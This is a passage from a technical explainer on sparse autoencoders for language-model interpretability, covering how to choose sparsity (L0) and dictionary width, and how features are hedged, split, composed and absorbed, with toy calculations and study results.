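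They repeated the comparison at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with a billion tokens per dictionary. The minimum was at about 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU.

Most of the published dictionaries they could check had an L0 below 100, and they conclude that researchers commonly set L0 too low. That is plausible, but their results show that the best L0 depends on the dictionary's width, and they tested only a few layers of two small models. An L0 of 50 could be right for a narrow dictionary or a different layer.

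If they are right, mixed directions are a problem for steering as well as for interpreting latents. Steering means adding a latent's direction to the activation to change the model's output. A mixed direction would push the model towards combinations that never occurred in training, such as a token that represents a dog, a cat and a fish all at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this helps explain why steering with sparse autoencoders has often worked poorly.

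They acknowledge that c_dec has limits. On a flat curve like Gemma's, the exact minimum means little, so they recommend the measure mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low. It also agrees imperfectly with probing results, especially at high L0. They tried adjusting L0 automatically during training to minimise c_dec, which worked very well on toy models but needed a lot of manual tuning on language models.

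A single L0 may not be right for a whole dictionary. At layer 12, they projected training activations onto each latent's direction and plotted how often each value occurred. Mixed latents overlap with many unrelated inputs, so mixing should widen the peak around zero. The peak was wide at an L0 of 10 and at 2,000, and narrow at 200. At 750 it was narrower still, but a second large hump appeared at values above 10.

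They think some latents had become cleaner at 750 while others had become more mixed, so the same L0 was too low for some and too high for others. BatchTopK can't easily correct this because it has a single threshold. JumpReLU can adjust each latent's threshold separately, and at high L0 its c_dec rose much less and its probing scores were much better.

### A lower answer from the first-letter task

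An earlier study of the same Gemma model points to a much lower L0. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested how well single latents in the first Gemma Scope dictionaries detect the first letter of a word. They scored each latent on three measures:

- precision, the share of the latent's firings that are correct
- recall, the share of the relevant words on which it fires
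- F1, which combines the two and equals 1 only if both are perfect

F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and about 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25. Latents in dictionaries with a low L0 tended to have high precision and low recall, while those in dictionaries with a high L0 tended to fire on most of the right words but also on many wrong ones.

Neither the model nor the width explains the gap between this and an L0 of 200. The Gemma Scope dictionaries had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, on either side of the 32,768 in the later study. They used JumpReLU, while the later study mostly used BatchTopK, but JumpReLU had the higher optimum of the two at layer 12. David Chanin is the first author of both papers. In the earlier one, Chanin and colleagues warned against reading an optimal L0 from their plots, because the results also varied by letter. The letter task covers only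 26 closely related concepts, while the later study used more than 100 varied probing tasks.

The drop in interpretability scores that Balagansky and colleagues found for TopK and BatchTopK at larger budgets also points to a lower L0.

The results most likely differ because the two studies measured different things. A latent can point in the right direction and still fire at the wrong times. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a large synthetic test where they could check both direction and firing. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies meant to resemble those in language, and a true L0 of 34. They trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents on it at L0 values from 15 to 45. Recall rose with L0 and precision fell, as in the first-letter task. An L0 of 25 seemed to suit most designs. This is below the true L0, as expected, since the dictionary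 has room for only a quarter of the features.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used the same synthetic data to test which of the two k-sparse probing rewards. He trained 35 dictionaries, using five designs at seven values of L0 each. The latents' directions still closely matched the true features at high L0. In most designs, however, firing accuracy, measured by F1, fell once L0 passed a clear optimum.

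Probing scores correlated more strongly with how well the directions matched than with how accurately the latents fired. When probes used 16 latents to detect a single feature, the rank correlation of probing scores was 0.49 with the match of directions and −0.22 with firing accuracy. With one latent, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.31. Chanin explains that a probe can learn its own threshold for each latent. Weak firing on many wrong inputs therefore lowers a latent's probing score only slightly, though it would lower the score a lot in the first-letter task, where every firing counts.

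So an L0 of around 200 may give the best directions at these layers of Gemma-2-2B, and a lower L0 may give latents that work best as detectors without adjustment. This is an inference from synthetic data. A direct test would score one set of Gemma dictionaries on both the quality of their directions and their accuracy as detectors, for the same concepts.

Even a well-chosen L0 doesn't guarantee correct features. In *SynthSAEBench*, no design's average F1 exceeded about 0.88 at any L0. Results were much worse on the different synthetic data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), where three of four designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even with hyperparameters fully aligned to the data. The exact recovery in the 50-feature model therefore depended on an easy problem as well as the right L0.

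### A procedure for choosing L0

The evidence supports using several measures together, roughly in this order:

1. **Fix the width and the sparsity rule.** The best L0 depends on both, so a value from someone else's dictionary is only a starting point.
2. **Train over a wide range.** For a model like Gemma-2-2B, values of 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 would cover both of the answers above. Use at least two seeds for each.
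3. **Plot c_dec against L0.** Discard the values on the steep part at the left. If the rest of the curve is flat, ignore the exact position of its minimum.
4. **Run k-sparse probing on the remaining dictionaries.** When Chanin repeatedly scored one fixed dictionary on a suite of 113 datasets, accuracy at k = 5 varied so little that a difference of 0.008 between two scores would be reliable. Differences between training runs can be larger. When he compared four similar designs at k = 16, each of three training seeds produced a different winner.
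5. **Check some single latents.** Choose a few concepts that matter to the project, find the best latent for each, and measure its precision and recall at each remaining L0.
6. **Choose according to use.** If people will treat each latent as a detector, favour the L0 with the best F1. If the directions matter more, as in steering, favour the probing peak.

Someone who can do only one training run should probably set L0 too high rather than too low, and start training with L0 above its final value. In the toy models, too low an L0 damaged every latent, while too high an L0 left many of them intact. Raising the threshold of a latent can also stop it from firing too often, but it can't fix a direction that mixes features. JumpReLU is the safer choice because it worked better at a high L0 on Gemma.

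## Choosing the size of the dictionary

The best L0 depends on the dictionary's width, so the user has to choose the width first. Researchers have trained dictionaries with as few as 128 latents and as many as 34 million. A wider dictionary usually reconstructs activations more accurately, but a wide dictionary also breaks features into pieces. A narrow one mixes features together, and quite possibly no width avoids both problems.

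### Too few latents

A dictionary with fewer latents than the model has features must leave some features out. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that when features are correlated, training doesn't produce the ideal dictionary, in which each latent represents a single feature. A latent can lower the error by also representing part of a feature that has no latent of its own. They call this hedging.

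Suppose 30% of inputs contain only feature 1, another 10% contain features 1 and 2 together, and the rest contain neither. Feature 2 never occurs alone, just as a text about algebra is always a text about mathematics. The features are at right angles and have strength 1. The dictionary has a single latent, with no offsets and the same direction for its encoder and decoder. If that direction makes an angle θ with feature 1, leaning towards feature 2, the expected error is

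0.3 sin²θ + 0.1 (1 − sin 2θ)

The left-hand term comes from inputs with feature 1 alone, and the right-hand term from inputs with both.

| Tilt towards feature 2 | Error from feature 1 alone | Error from both together | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 10° | 0.009 | 0.066 | 0.075 |
| 17° | 0.026 | 0.044 | 0.070 |
| 30° | 0.075 | 0.013 | 0.088 |
| 45° | 0.150 | 0 | 0.150 |

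If the latent points exactly at feature 1, the expected error is 0.100. Tilting it about 17° toward feature 2 lowers the error to 0.070, the minimum, so training tilts it. When used to detect feature 1, the tilted latent gives a reading of 0.96 if feature 1 is present alone and 1.25 if feature 2 is also present. Mixing at a low L0 has the same cause, but in that case the second latent exists and can't fire.

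The best angle satisfies

tan 2θ = 2 × P(both) / P(feature 1 alone)

so the tilt grows as the features occur together more often. If they occur together 30% of the time and feature 1 occurs alone 10% of the time, the best angle is about 40°, almost midway between them. The formula also fits a dictionary that Chanin and colleagues trained on data where feature 2 was present in a fifth of the inputs containing feature 1. It predicts that the latent's overlap with feature 2 is 0.24 times its overlap with feature 1, and the actual ratio was about a quarter.

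A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help in these cases. Feature 2 appears only on inputs where the latent already fires, so tilting the latent never makes it fire more often. With λ at 0.1, tilting raises the expected penalty only from 0.040 to 0.041, while it reduces the error by 0.030.

The penalty can help when the correlation is weak and positive and feature 2 sometimes occurs alone. A latent with a positive component of feature 2 then also fires on inputs that contain only feature 2, which increases the penalty. In one test, feature 2 was present in 20% of the inputs with feature 1 and 10% of the others. The latent hedged at λ = 0.001 but pointed exactly at feature 1 at λ = 0.1. With the two percentages swapped, the latent had a negative component of feature 2. A stronger penalty made no difference, because a negative component doesn't cause extra firings.

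When the two features were independent, the latent learned feature 1 correctly. The decoder's offset included feature 2 at a strength of 0.2, exactly the share of inputs that contained it. This supports the explanation suggested earlier for mixing at a low L0, in which the offset represents the average of a missing feature.

With a second latent, the dictionary recovered both features exactly, whether they were positively or negatively correlated, even at λ = 0.001. But when one feature never occurs without the other, adding a second latent replaces hedging with absorption.

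### Hedging in language models

Nobody can list the features that a real dictionary leaves out, so Chanin and colleagues measure hedging indirectly. If a latent contains part of a missing feature, then giving that feature its own latent should pull that part out of the old one. Their measure, hedging degree, works as follows:

1. Train a dictionary. They used 250 million tokens.
2. Make two copies, add 64 new latents to one of them, and train both on the same further 250 million tokens.
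3. For each original latent, take the difference between its decoder directions in the two copies.
4. Measure how much of this difference lies in the space that the new latents' directions span.
5. Subtract the amount that 64 random directions would capture, and average over the original latents.

In the example above, the original latent points along (0.96, 0.29) in the copy without additions. If a new latent learned feature 2 and the old one moved to (1, 0), the difference would be (0.04, −0.29), with a length of 0.29 along the new latent's direction. The comparison with random directions is necessary because 64 random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions capture on average about a sixth of the length of any change. Chanin and colleagues use decoder directions because, in their account, a new child latent changes an absorbed parent's encoder but not its decoder.

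They applied this to layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries from 128 to 65,536 latents. The hedging degree was far higher at 4,096 latents and below than in wider dictionaries, but it didn't reach zero at any width. BatchTopK dictionaries hedged more than L1 ones, possibly because the L1 penalty discourages hedging between weakly correlated features.

In a separate case study, they added a single latent to an L1 dictionary of 8,192 latents. The new latent learned to fire on web-page code that loads CSS stylesheets. An existing latent for "rel" lost more of the new latent's direction than any other. "Rel" is an HTML attribute that mainly appears in links to stylesheets but can also introduce other files. The toy models hedge when a general and a specific feature are related in this way.

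Varying L0 from about 5 to 200 had much less effect on hedging degree than varying the width. This is consistent with the evidence that a low L0 causes mixing, because hedging degree detects only mixing that goes away when the dictionary gets more latents. If latents mix features because too few can fire, adding 64 more won't necessarily separate them. The absolute values are hard to interpret because hedging degree rises with the number of added latents, up to about 250. It is most useful for comparing dictionaries that received the same number of extra latents.

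Chanin and colleagues expect hedging to be the norm in language models, because even extremely wide dictionaries seem to miss features and nearly every feature is correlated with another. Their experiments stop at about 65,000 latents and models of 2 billion parameters, so it is unknown how much hedging remains in a dictionary of several million latents.

### Splitting and composed latents

Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but leads to more feature splitting. A single latent for mathematics might split into one for algebra and another for geometry. In their first-letter study, Chanin and colleagues found such a split in a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents, where one latent fires on tokens that begin with a lower-case "l" and another on tokens that begin with a capital "L".

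They detect splits with k-sparse probing. If a probe on two latents classifies a concept much better than a probe on the best single latent, the second latent probably covers cases the first one misses. They count a rise in F1 of more than 0.03 as a split. Adding a second latent raised F1 by more than this for the letter L but hardly changed it for N. Splits were more common at low L0.

A split of this kind needn't be a problem. Both latents are easy to identify, and someone studying capitalisation would rather have two. It does harm if a researcher finds the lower-case latent and assumes it is the only one for L. Absorption, which also increases with width, is worse because the missing cases are scattered among latents that seem to be about something else.

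A larger dictionary can also fail to improve the reconstruction. He et al. compared dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, at the same L0, on the outputs of Qwen3-1.7B's attention layers. The larger dictionaries preserved the model's predictions less consistently. He et al. suggest that feature splitting and absorption are responsible, but they didn't test this.

Larger dictionaries also merge features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, while a larger one might have nine, one for each combination. The sparsity penalty favours the nine latents for the same reason it favoured the latent for "A and B together" in the three-arrows example, even though no latent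 then represents "blue" on its own.

The number of these composed latents that a dictionary learns depends on what else the extra latents could represent. Suppose the features are at right angles with strength 1, and λ is 0.1. A "blue square" latent points along (0.71, 0.71) and fires at 1.41, for a penalty of 0.14. Separate latents for blue and square would have a total penalty of 0.20, so the composed latent lowers the loss by 0.06 each time a blue square occurs. A latent for a feature that the dictionary lacks would lower the loss by about 0.9 each time the feature occurs, since it removes an error of 1 and adds a penalty of 0.1.

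Training should therefore produce the composed latent rather than one for the missing feature if blue squares are more than about 15 times as common as that feature. Concepts in language differ in frequency by far more than that, so common combinations could easily take up latents that would otherwise represent rare concepts. TopK has no sparsity penalty, but it similarly favors the composed latent because using one latent for a blue square instead of two frees the other to reduce the error elsewhere.

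### Concepts arranged on a circle

The circle of weekdays mentioned earlier needs more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no choice of axes divides it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude, for example, can plausibly be divided into two independent features. Dog breeds can be divided because a word normally names only one breed. A circle can't be divided in either way. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 represents days of the week, months and the years of the twentieth century on circles, and that Mistral 7B does the same for days and months.

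A circle occupies only two dimensions, but a dictionary can achieve a lower loss by using many latents for it. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Strengths can't be negative, so a dictionary that uses horizontal and vertical directions needs four latents: left, right, up and down. Most days require two active latents, and with λ at 0.1 the average penalty is about 0.127. A dictionary with one latent pointing at each day needs only one active latent per day, so the penalty is 0.1. Both dictionaries can reconstruct every day perfectly, so the one with seven latents has the lower loss.

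Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call such a curved arrangement of a concept's values a manifold. In their terms, latents capture a manifold globally when combinations of a compact group of them cover all of it, and locally when each latent covers a small region. In the weekday example, the four latents capture the manifold globally and the seven capture it locally.

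Reading each weekday latent separately would miss the circle, but it can be recovered by examining the latents together, because latents that cover the same circle have similar directions. Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping latents by cosine similarity, reconstructing activations using only one group at a time, and looking for shapes in the result. Their experiments altering the activations also indicated that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

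Researchers now disagree about whether seven latents misrepresent the weekdays. Engels and colleagues reported that the circle represents time continuously, since early hours shift a day's representation towards the previous day and late hours shift it towards the next. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. They gradually moved an early-layer activation around the circle and found that the model's output changed little near each day and rapidly in between. Clock times shifted the representation by at most 6.3°, compared with the 44° to 60° between neighbouring days, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them.

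If Gupta and colleagues are right, the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle, and using one latent for each day is a reasonable way to describe them. This description still leaves out the order of the days, which can be seen only from how the seven directions are arranged.

A continuous circle can be divided into any number of pieces. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained L1 dictionaries on points spread around a circle. With 4, 8 or 24 latents, each latent covered an arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until the dictionary had dozens of latents. They worry that a large dictionary could keep dividing a few common manifolds instead of learning rarer features.

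Their model of this treats training as a division of latents among features. If feature *i* has frequency pᵢ and receives nᵢ latents, the total loss is

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

where Lᵢ is the loss on that feature when it is present. For an ordinary one-directional feature, L drops once, when the feature gets its first latent, and further latents add nothing. A dictionary with N latents then learns the N most common features. For a manifold, L may continue to fall in proportion to n^(−β). Suppose the frequency of the feature at rank *i* falls in proportion to i^(−1−α). If β is smaller than α, dividing manifolds remains worthwhile for so long that the share of latents spent on new features shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows.

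In a simulation where the most common feature was the only manifold, a dictionary with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features. Nobody knows α or β for a real language model, so this result shows only what could happen. There is also some evidence against it happening in real models, because the dictionaries stopped dividing the manifold early when the points' distance from the centre also varied. Michaud and colleagues consider this possibly their most important observation, since real manifolds may have this shape.

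### Whether any size gives the true units

Leask and colleagues argue that no dictionary size produces a canonical set of units, which they define as one that is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit divides into smaller ones. Some researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain exactly the model's own features. Leask and colleagues tested completeness by combining dictionaries of different sizes, and atomicity by training a second autoencoder on the latents of the first.

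Stitching combines latents from dictionaries of different sizes. The paper tested it on eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. Each latent in a larger dictionary was compared with the most similar decoder direction in a smaller one. For GPT-2, the paper calls a latent novel if this cosine similarity was below 0.7. Adding a novel latent to the smaller dictionary usually reduced that dictionary's error, so the latent carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked.

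Adding a latent with a higher similarity usually increased the error, because the reconstruction then included the same information twice. If the smaller dictionary already reconstructs an activation of (1, 0) exactly and the added latent also contributes (1, 0), the reconstruction becomes (2, 0) and the error rises from 0 to 1. Leask and colleagues therefore removed the smaller dictionary's counterparts of such latents when they added them. They went from 768 latents to 12,288 in four stages by adding the novel latents and then swapping in the others. Both kinds of step reduced the error on average.

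The novel latents show that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. Some of the exchanged latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". This suggested that the larger dictionaries contain composed latents.

To take these apart, Leask and colleagues trained a second-level autoencoder, or meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary rather than on the model's activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to describe each direction. It divided a latent for Albert Einstein into parts including scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with a capital E. To test such divisions, they gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's parts and had it pick the original latent out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

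The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary small dictionary. When Leask and colleagues replaced the second-level directions with the closest ones from such a dictionary, reconstruction got only slightly worse. This is good evidence that latents in the larger dictionary share directions with more general latents.

The decomposition is weaker evidence that the Einstein latent is only a sum of parts. The second-level autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the remainder could include something specific to Einstein. It also has to describe each direction with few latents, so a form of the penalty that favours composed latents applies to it too. Some of the parts it found look doubtful. For example, it divided a latent for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The capital E among the Einstein latent's parts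 is also what we would expect from absorption, as with the S in "short".

The experiments also don't show that language models lack canonical features. The toy models were built with true features, and dictionaries still miss or merge them. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and they studied only two models and no very large dictionaries.

One reply is that a decomposition can be useful without being unique. A biologist can sort the same animals by species or by family, and which is better depends on the question. Leask and colleagues accept much of this, and recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. A latent that accurately detects toxic text on new examples is still accurate if a wider dictionary would split it. *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure*, a workshop paper, offers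 some support for treating the different levels as related. It describes splitting in dictionaries trained on vectors that summarise whole documents, and groups related latents into hierarchical "feature families".

This reply works well against the demand for uniqueness and fairly well against the demand for atomic units, but it doesn't help with completeness. Someone who searches a dictionary for a latent about deception and finds none can't conclude that the model doesn't represent deception, because a wider dictionary might have one.

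### Settling on a width

For a model like Gemma-2-2B, the hedging results are a reason to avoid dictionaries of about 4,096 latents or fewer. The published sizes of about 16,000 and 65,000 are sensible starting points. The choice should then depend mostly on how rare the concepts of interest are. Parts of speech are common concepts, so a project on them may do better with the narrower dictionary, where absorption is lower. A project on individual chemical elements probably needs a wide dictionary, because Anthropic's larger dictionary had latents for particular elements that a smaller one lacked.

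Comparing dictionaries of two widths shows what the extra latents add. The extra width captures new information if many latents in the wider dictionary have no close match in the narrower one, but if most have a match, it mainly divides or recombines what the narrower dictionary already captured. The similarity threshold for a match depends on the model. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma. Within a single dictionary, large groups of latents with cosine similarities near 1 suggest that many latents cover the same manifold.

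For any concept that matters to the project, it also helps to compare a probe on one latent with a probe on two or three. If the larger probe scores much higher, the user should treat its latents as a group. Nested dictionaries, which are trained at several widths at once, remove the need to choose a single width, but their narrow inner levels are prone to hedging.

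## Testing whether a general latent misses some of its cases

Feature absorption can keep a latent from ever firing on some of the cases it seems to cover, even if the latent looks reliable in every example a researcher checks. Chanin and colleagues give the example of a latent for US cities that doesn't fire on New York or Detroit because each city has its own latent.

Absorption arises when two features form a hierarchy, meaning that one of them, the child, occurs only when the other, the parent, does. "Short" always begins with S, so the feature for the word "short" is a child of the feature for beginning with S. A dictionary has absorbed the parent when two things are true:

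- The parent's latent fires when the parent is present without the child, but not when the child is present too.
- The child's latent has a decoder direction that combines the child's direction with the parent's.

The autoencoder can still reconstruct the activation perfectly, because the child's latent adds the parent's direction whenever it fires. Reconstruction error therefore doesn't reveal the problem.

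### Why training produces the gap

Suppose the parent feature points along (1, 0) and the child feature along (0, 1), each with strength 1. The parent is present in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%, always with the parent. The correct dictionary has one latent along each axis. In the absorbed dictionary, the parent's latent still points along (1, 0), but the child's latent points along (0.71, 0.71).

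| Features present | Share of inputs | Strengths in the correct dictionary (parent, child) | Strengths in the absorbed dictionary (parent, child) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 20% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| Neither | 75% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Average total strength | | 0.30 | 0.271 |
| Average number active (L0) | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so the L1 penalty decides between them, and it favours the absorbed one.

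Chanin and colleagues trained an L1 dictionary with four latents on data containing the parent and child features at these frequencies and two unrelated features. When the child occurred independently of the parent, the dictionary recovered all four features. When the child occurred only with the parent, the parent's latent stopped firing in the cases where the child was present, and the child's latent came to include the parent's direction. The latents for the unrelated features stayed correct.

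Training can reach this result in small steps. Write δ for how much of the parent's direction the child's latent has taken over, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). When both features are present, the strengths are

parent's latent = 1 − δ

child's latent = √(1 + δ²)

Their total is 2 at δ = 0, 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. It falls throughout this range, so any increase in absorption lowers the penalty. Chanin and colleagues prove the same result for a simpler autoencoder whose decoder directions may have any length.

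A penalty on the number of active latents, as in JumpReLU, also favours the absorbed dictionary, since L0 falls from 0.30 to 0.25. But L0 falls only once the parent's latent is completely inactive, so merely weakening that latent doesn't reduce the penalty.

Under a fixed budget of active latents, absorption frees a slot for other features, as the "blue square" latent did. Chanin and colleagues tested this with BatchTopK on 12 features. The parent was present in 40% of inputs, the child in 60% of those, and each of the other ten features in 15% of all inputs. Inputs therefore had an average of 2.14 features, but the budget was 2, so a correct dictionary has to leave something out. An absorbed dictionary needs only 1.9 latents on average and can copy everything. The trained dictionary showed clear absorption. With a budget above 2.14, both dictionaries could copy every input perfectly, so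 the loss would no longer favour the absorbed one.

Absorption is less complete when features vary in strength. In another toy model, the parent's strength varied while the child's stayed at 1. The child's latent added a nearly fixed amount of the parent's direction, about 0.78, and the parent's latent supplied the rest. The parent's latent fired at 0.22 when the parent's true strength was 1, at 0.12 when it was 0.9, and not at all when it was 0.75. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption.

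### The word "short"

The best evidence of absorption in language models comes from spelling, where the correct answer is known for every word. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter it had to name. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations at the new word, then looked for the latent that best matched each probe. These latents classified words worse than the probes did in all the Gemma Scope dictionaries.

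One example comes from a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for layer 3, with an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that begin with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell that word and the probe classifies it correctly. Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fires instead.

The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much of the S direction to the activation as latent 6510 would.

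Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model uses this part of latent 1085, since the similarity alone doesn't show that it does. They used ablation, which means setting a latent to zero and measuring how the model's output changes. They measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Ablating latent 1085 changed this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by much less than 0.5.

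They then removed the S direction from latent 1085's decoder direction and repeated the ablation, this time removing only the rest of the latent's contribution. The large effect disappeared, so the model's answer depended on the part of latent 1085 that lies along the S direction.

### Counting absorbed cases

Chanin and colleagues turned this case study into a measurement, the absorption rate:

1. Train a linear probe for each letter.
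2. Find the letter's main latents with k-sparse probing. There may be several, as with the letter L.
3. List the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
4. On each of these words, estimate the effect of ablating each latent, and find the latent with the largest effect.
5. Count the word as absorbed if that latent's cosine similarity with the probe is above 0.025 and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.
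6. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

Suppose the probe correctly identifies 1,000 words that begin with S. The main latents don't activate on 120 of them, and 40 of those pass the test in step 5, so the absorption rate is 4%. The other 80 are misses that no other latent clearly explains, so a low absorption rate doesn't mean that the main latents activate on nearly all the words they should.

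Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and those with a lower L0. It varied a lot between letters but showed no obvious pattern across layers. They also found absorption in L1 dictionaries for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and in TopK dictionaries for the Llama model.

The cutoffs in step 5 are somewhat arbitrary, but Chanin and colleagues chose them from the middle of ranges they expect to give similar results. The required lead of 1, for instance, could be anywhere from 0.5 to 3. The rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out words on which several latents share the parent's direction or the main latent still fires weakly.

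The test also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because around layer 18 the model copies the first letter from the word's position to the position where it will give its answer. In later layers, ablating a latent at the word's position has little effect, whether or not the dictionary has absorbed the letter.

In an appendix, Chanin and colleagues describe a looser version that avoids these limits. It calculates what share of the activation's component along the probe direction each latent supplies, instead of using ablation. Suppose that for some word, the main latent supplies 10% of this component and two more specific latents supply 40% and 30%. If the thresholds are at most 20% for the main latent and at least 50% for the others together, the word counts as absorbed. It would not count under the original rule, because the main latent fired.

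Karvonen and colleagues included a measure of this kind in SAEBench, their set of standard tests for dictionaries. It covers all layers, partial absorption and absorption by several latents at once, but it gives weaker evidence about each word, because a latent can supply part of a direction that the model never uses.

Karvonen and colleagues compared seven designs on Gemma-2-2B. Going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents increased absorption in all of them, though only slightly in the nested design. A higher L0 reduced absorption, as expected from the budget argument above. ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty did worst, possibly because only the L1 penalty rewards every small step towards absorption. The results for Pythia-160M looked quite different, which they suggest is because such a small model represents spelling too weakly for the test to work well.

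### When a strong child weakens its parent

Absorption can also weaken a parent's latent without silencing it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) calls this the soft form of absorption, in which the parent's latent gets weaker as the child's gets stronger.

The formulas above show how this could happen. If δ is 0.5 and the parent's true strength is always 1 but the child's varies, the parent's latent fires at 1 minus half the child's strength.

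| True strength of the child | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.12 |
| 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.79 |

The copy is perfect in all three cases. The parent feature is equally strong in the top and bottom rows, but someone reading the parent's latent would conclude that it was four times as strong in the top row.

Grandien and colleagues use two measures to detect this. Activation dominance is the share of inputs on which the parent's latent fires at least as strongly as the child's, counting only inputs where both fire. In the table it is one in three. Conditional correlation is the rank correlation between the strength of the parent's latent and that of its strongest child, over inputs where at least one child fires. In the table it is −1.

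The dictionaries were trained on image representations from three models (CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4). Ordinary TopK dictionaries scored low on both measures, even for pairs of latents that usually fired together. Parent and child strengths were also poorly correlated in a design with a built-in hierarchy. So a dictionary can pass a test for parents that fail to fire and still give misleading strengths.

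This evidence is weaker than the evidence from spelling because nobody had a list of the true parents and children. For most designs, Grandien and colleagues inferred the pairs from how often one latent fired when another did. *Tree SAE* (2026) argues that a real child should fire only when its parent does, but that a latent can meet this condition without being a real child. In its example, such a latent fired only where the supposed parent was barely active, on text unrelated to the parent's concept. A low correlation between two such latents wouldn't indicate absorption.

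A child can also be stronger than its parent for good reason. Grandien and colleagues point out that a model may be more certain that a picture shows an egg than that it shows a chicken's egg. They tested only visual data, so it is unclear how common the soft form is in dictionaries trained on text.

### A threshold for keeping only the parent

Chanin and colleagues' derivation involves one child at a time. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies families with several children present at once, such as apple and banana under fruit. It derives a threshold for "absorption", but uses the word for a different outcome, in which a single parent latent replaces the latents of its children.

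In their model, each child's direction is the parent's direction plus a detail of length α, at right angles to the parent and to the other details. If *k* children are present, the activation contains the parent at strength *k* and one detail for each child. The loss is the squared error plus λ for each active latent. The table below also includes the dictionary without absorption, which their theorem does not cover. The losses in the table are for two children with α = 0.5.

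| Latents used | Number active | Squared error | Cost at λ = 0.4 | Cost at λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parent, and each detail separately | k + 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| One per child, each including the parent's direction | k | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| The parent only | 1 | α²k | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The parent-only dictionary becomes cheaper than the one with a latent per child when

λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

which is 0.5 in this example. With more children present, the threshold falls towards α², or 0.25. With only one child present there is no threshold, because a single latent for that child already copies the activation perfectly.

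The middle row is absorption as Chanin and colleagues define it, since the children's latents supply the parent's direction and no parent latent fires. Its loss is always λ lower than that of the row above, so in this model no penalty is small enough to give the dictionary without absorption the lowest loss. The HiPACE threshold is the point where the dictionary loses the children as well. Zhang and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't predict the skipped cases that the absorption rate counts.

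When they trained TopK dictionaries on data from this model, the switch came within one step of the predicted budget in 12 of 16 settings. The evidence from a language model is mixed. They preregistered a test on Pythia-160M that required a correlation of −0.6 or lower between the predicted threshold and their measure of absorption. The correlation was +0.41, which they traced to differences in family size. They then developed another measure, based on decoder directions, and fixed it before testing it on new word families. The correlations were −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. Those results are strong, but they come from one small model and a measure designed after the planned one had failed.

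### Telling absorption from hedging

Hedging can involve the same parent and child, but it happens when the dictionary has too few latents to give the child its own. Chanin and colleagues compare the two problems in their paper on hedging. The table adds the specific signs seen in their toy models.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
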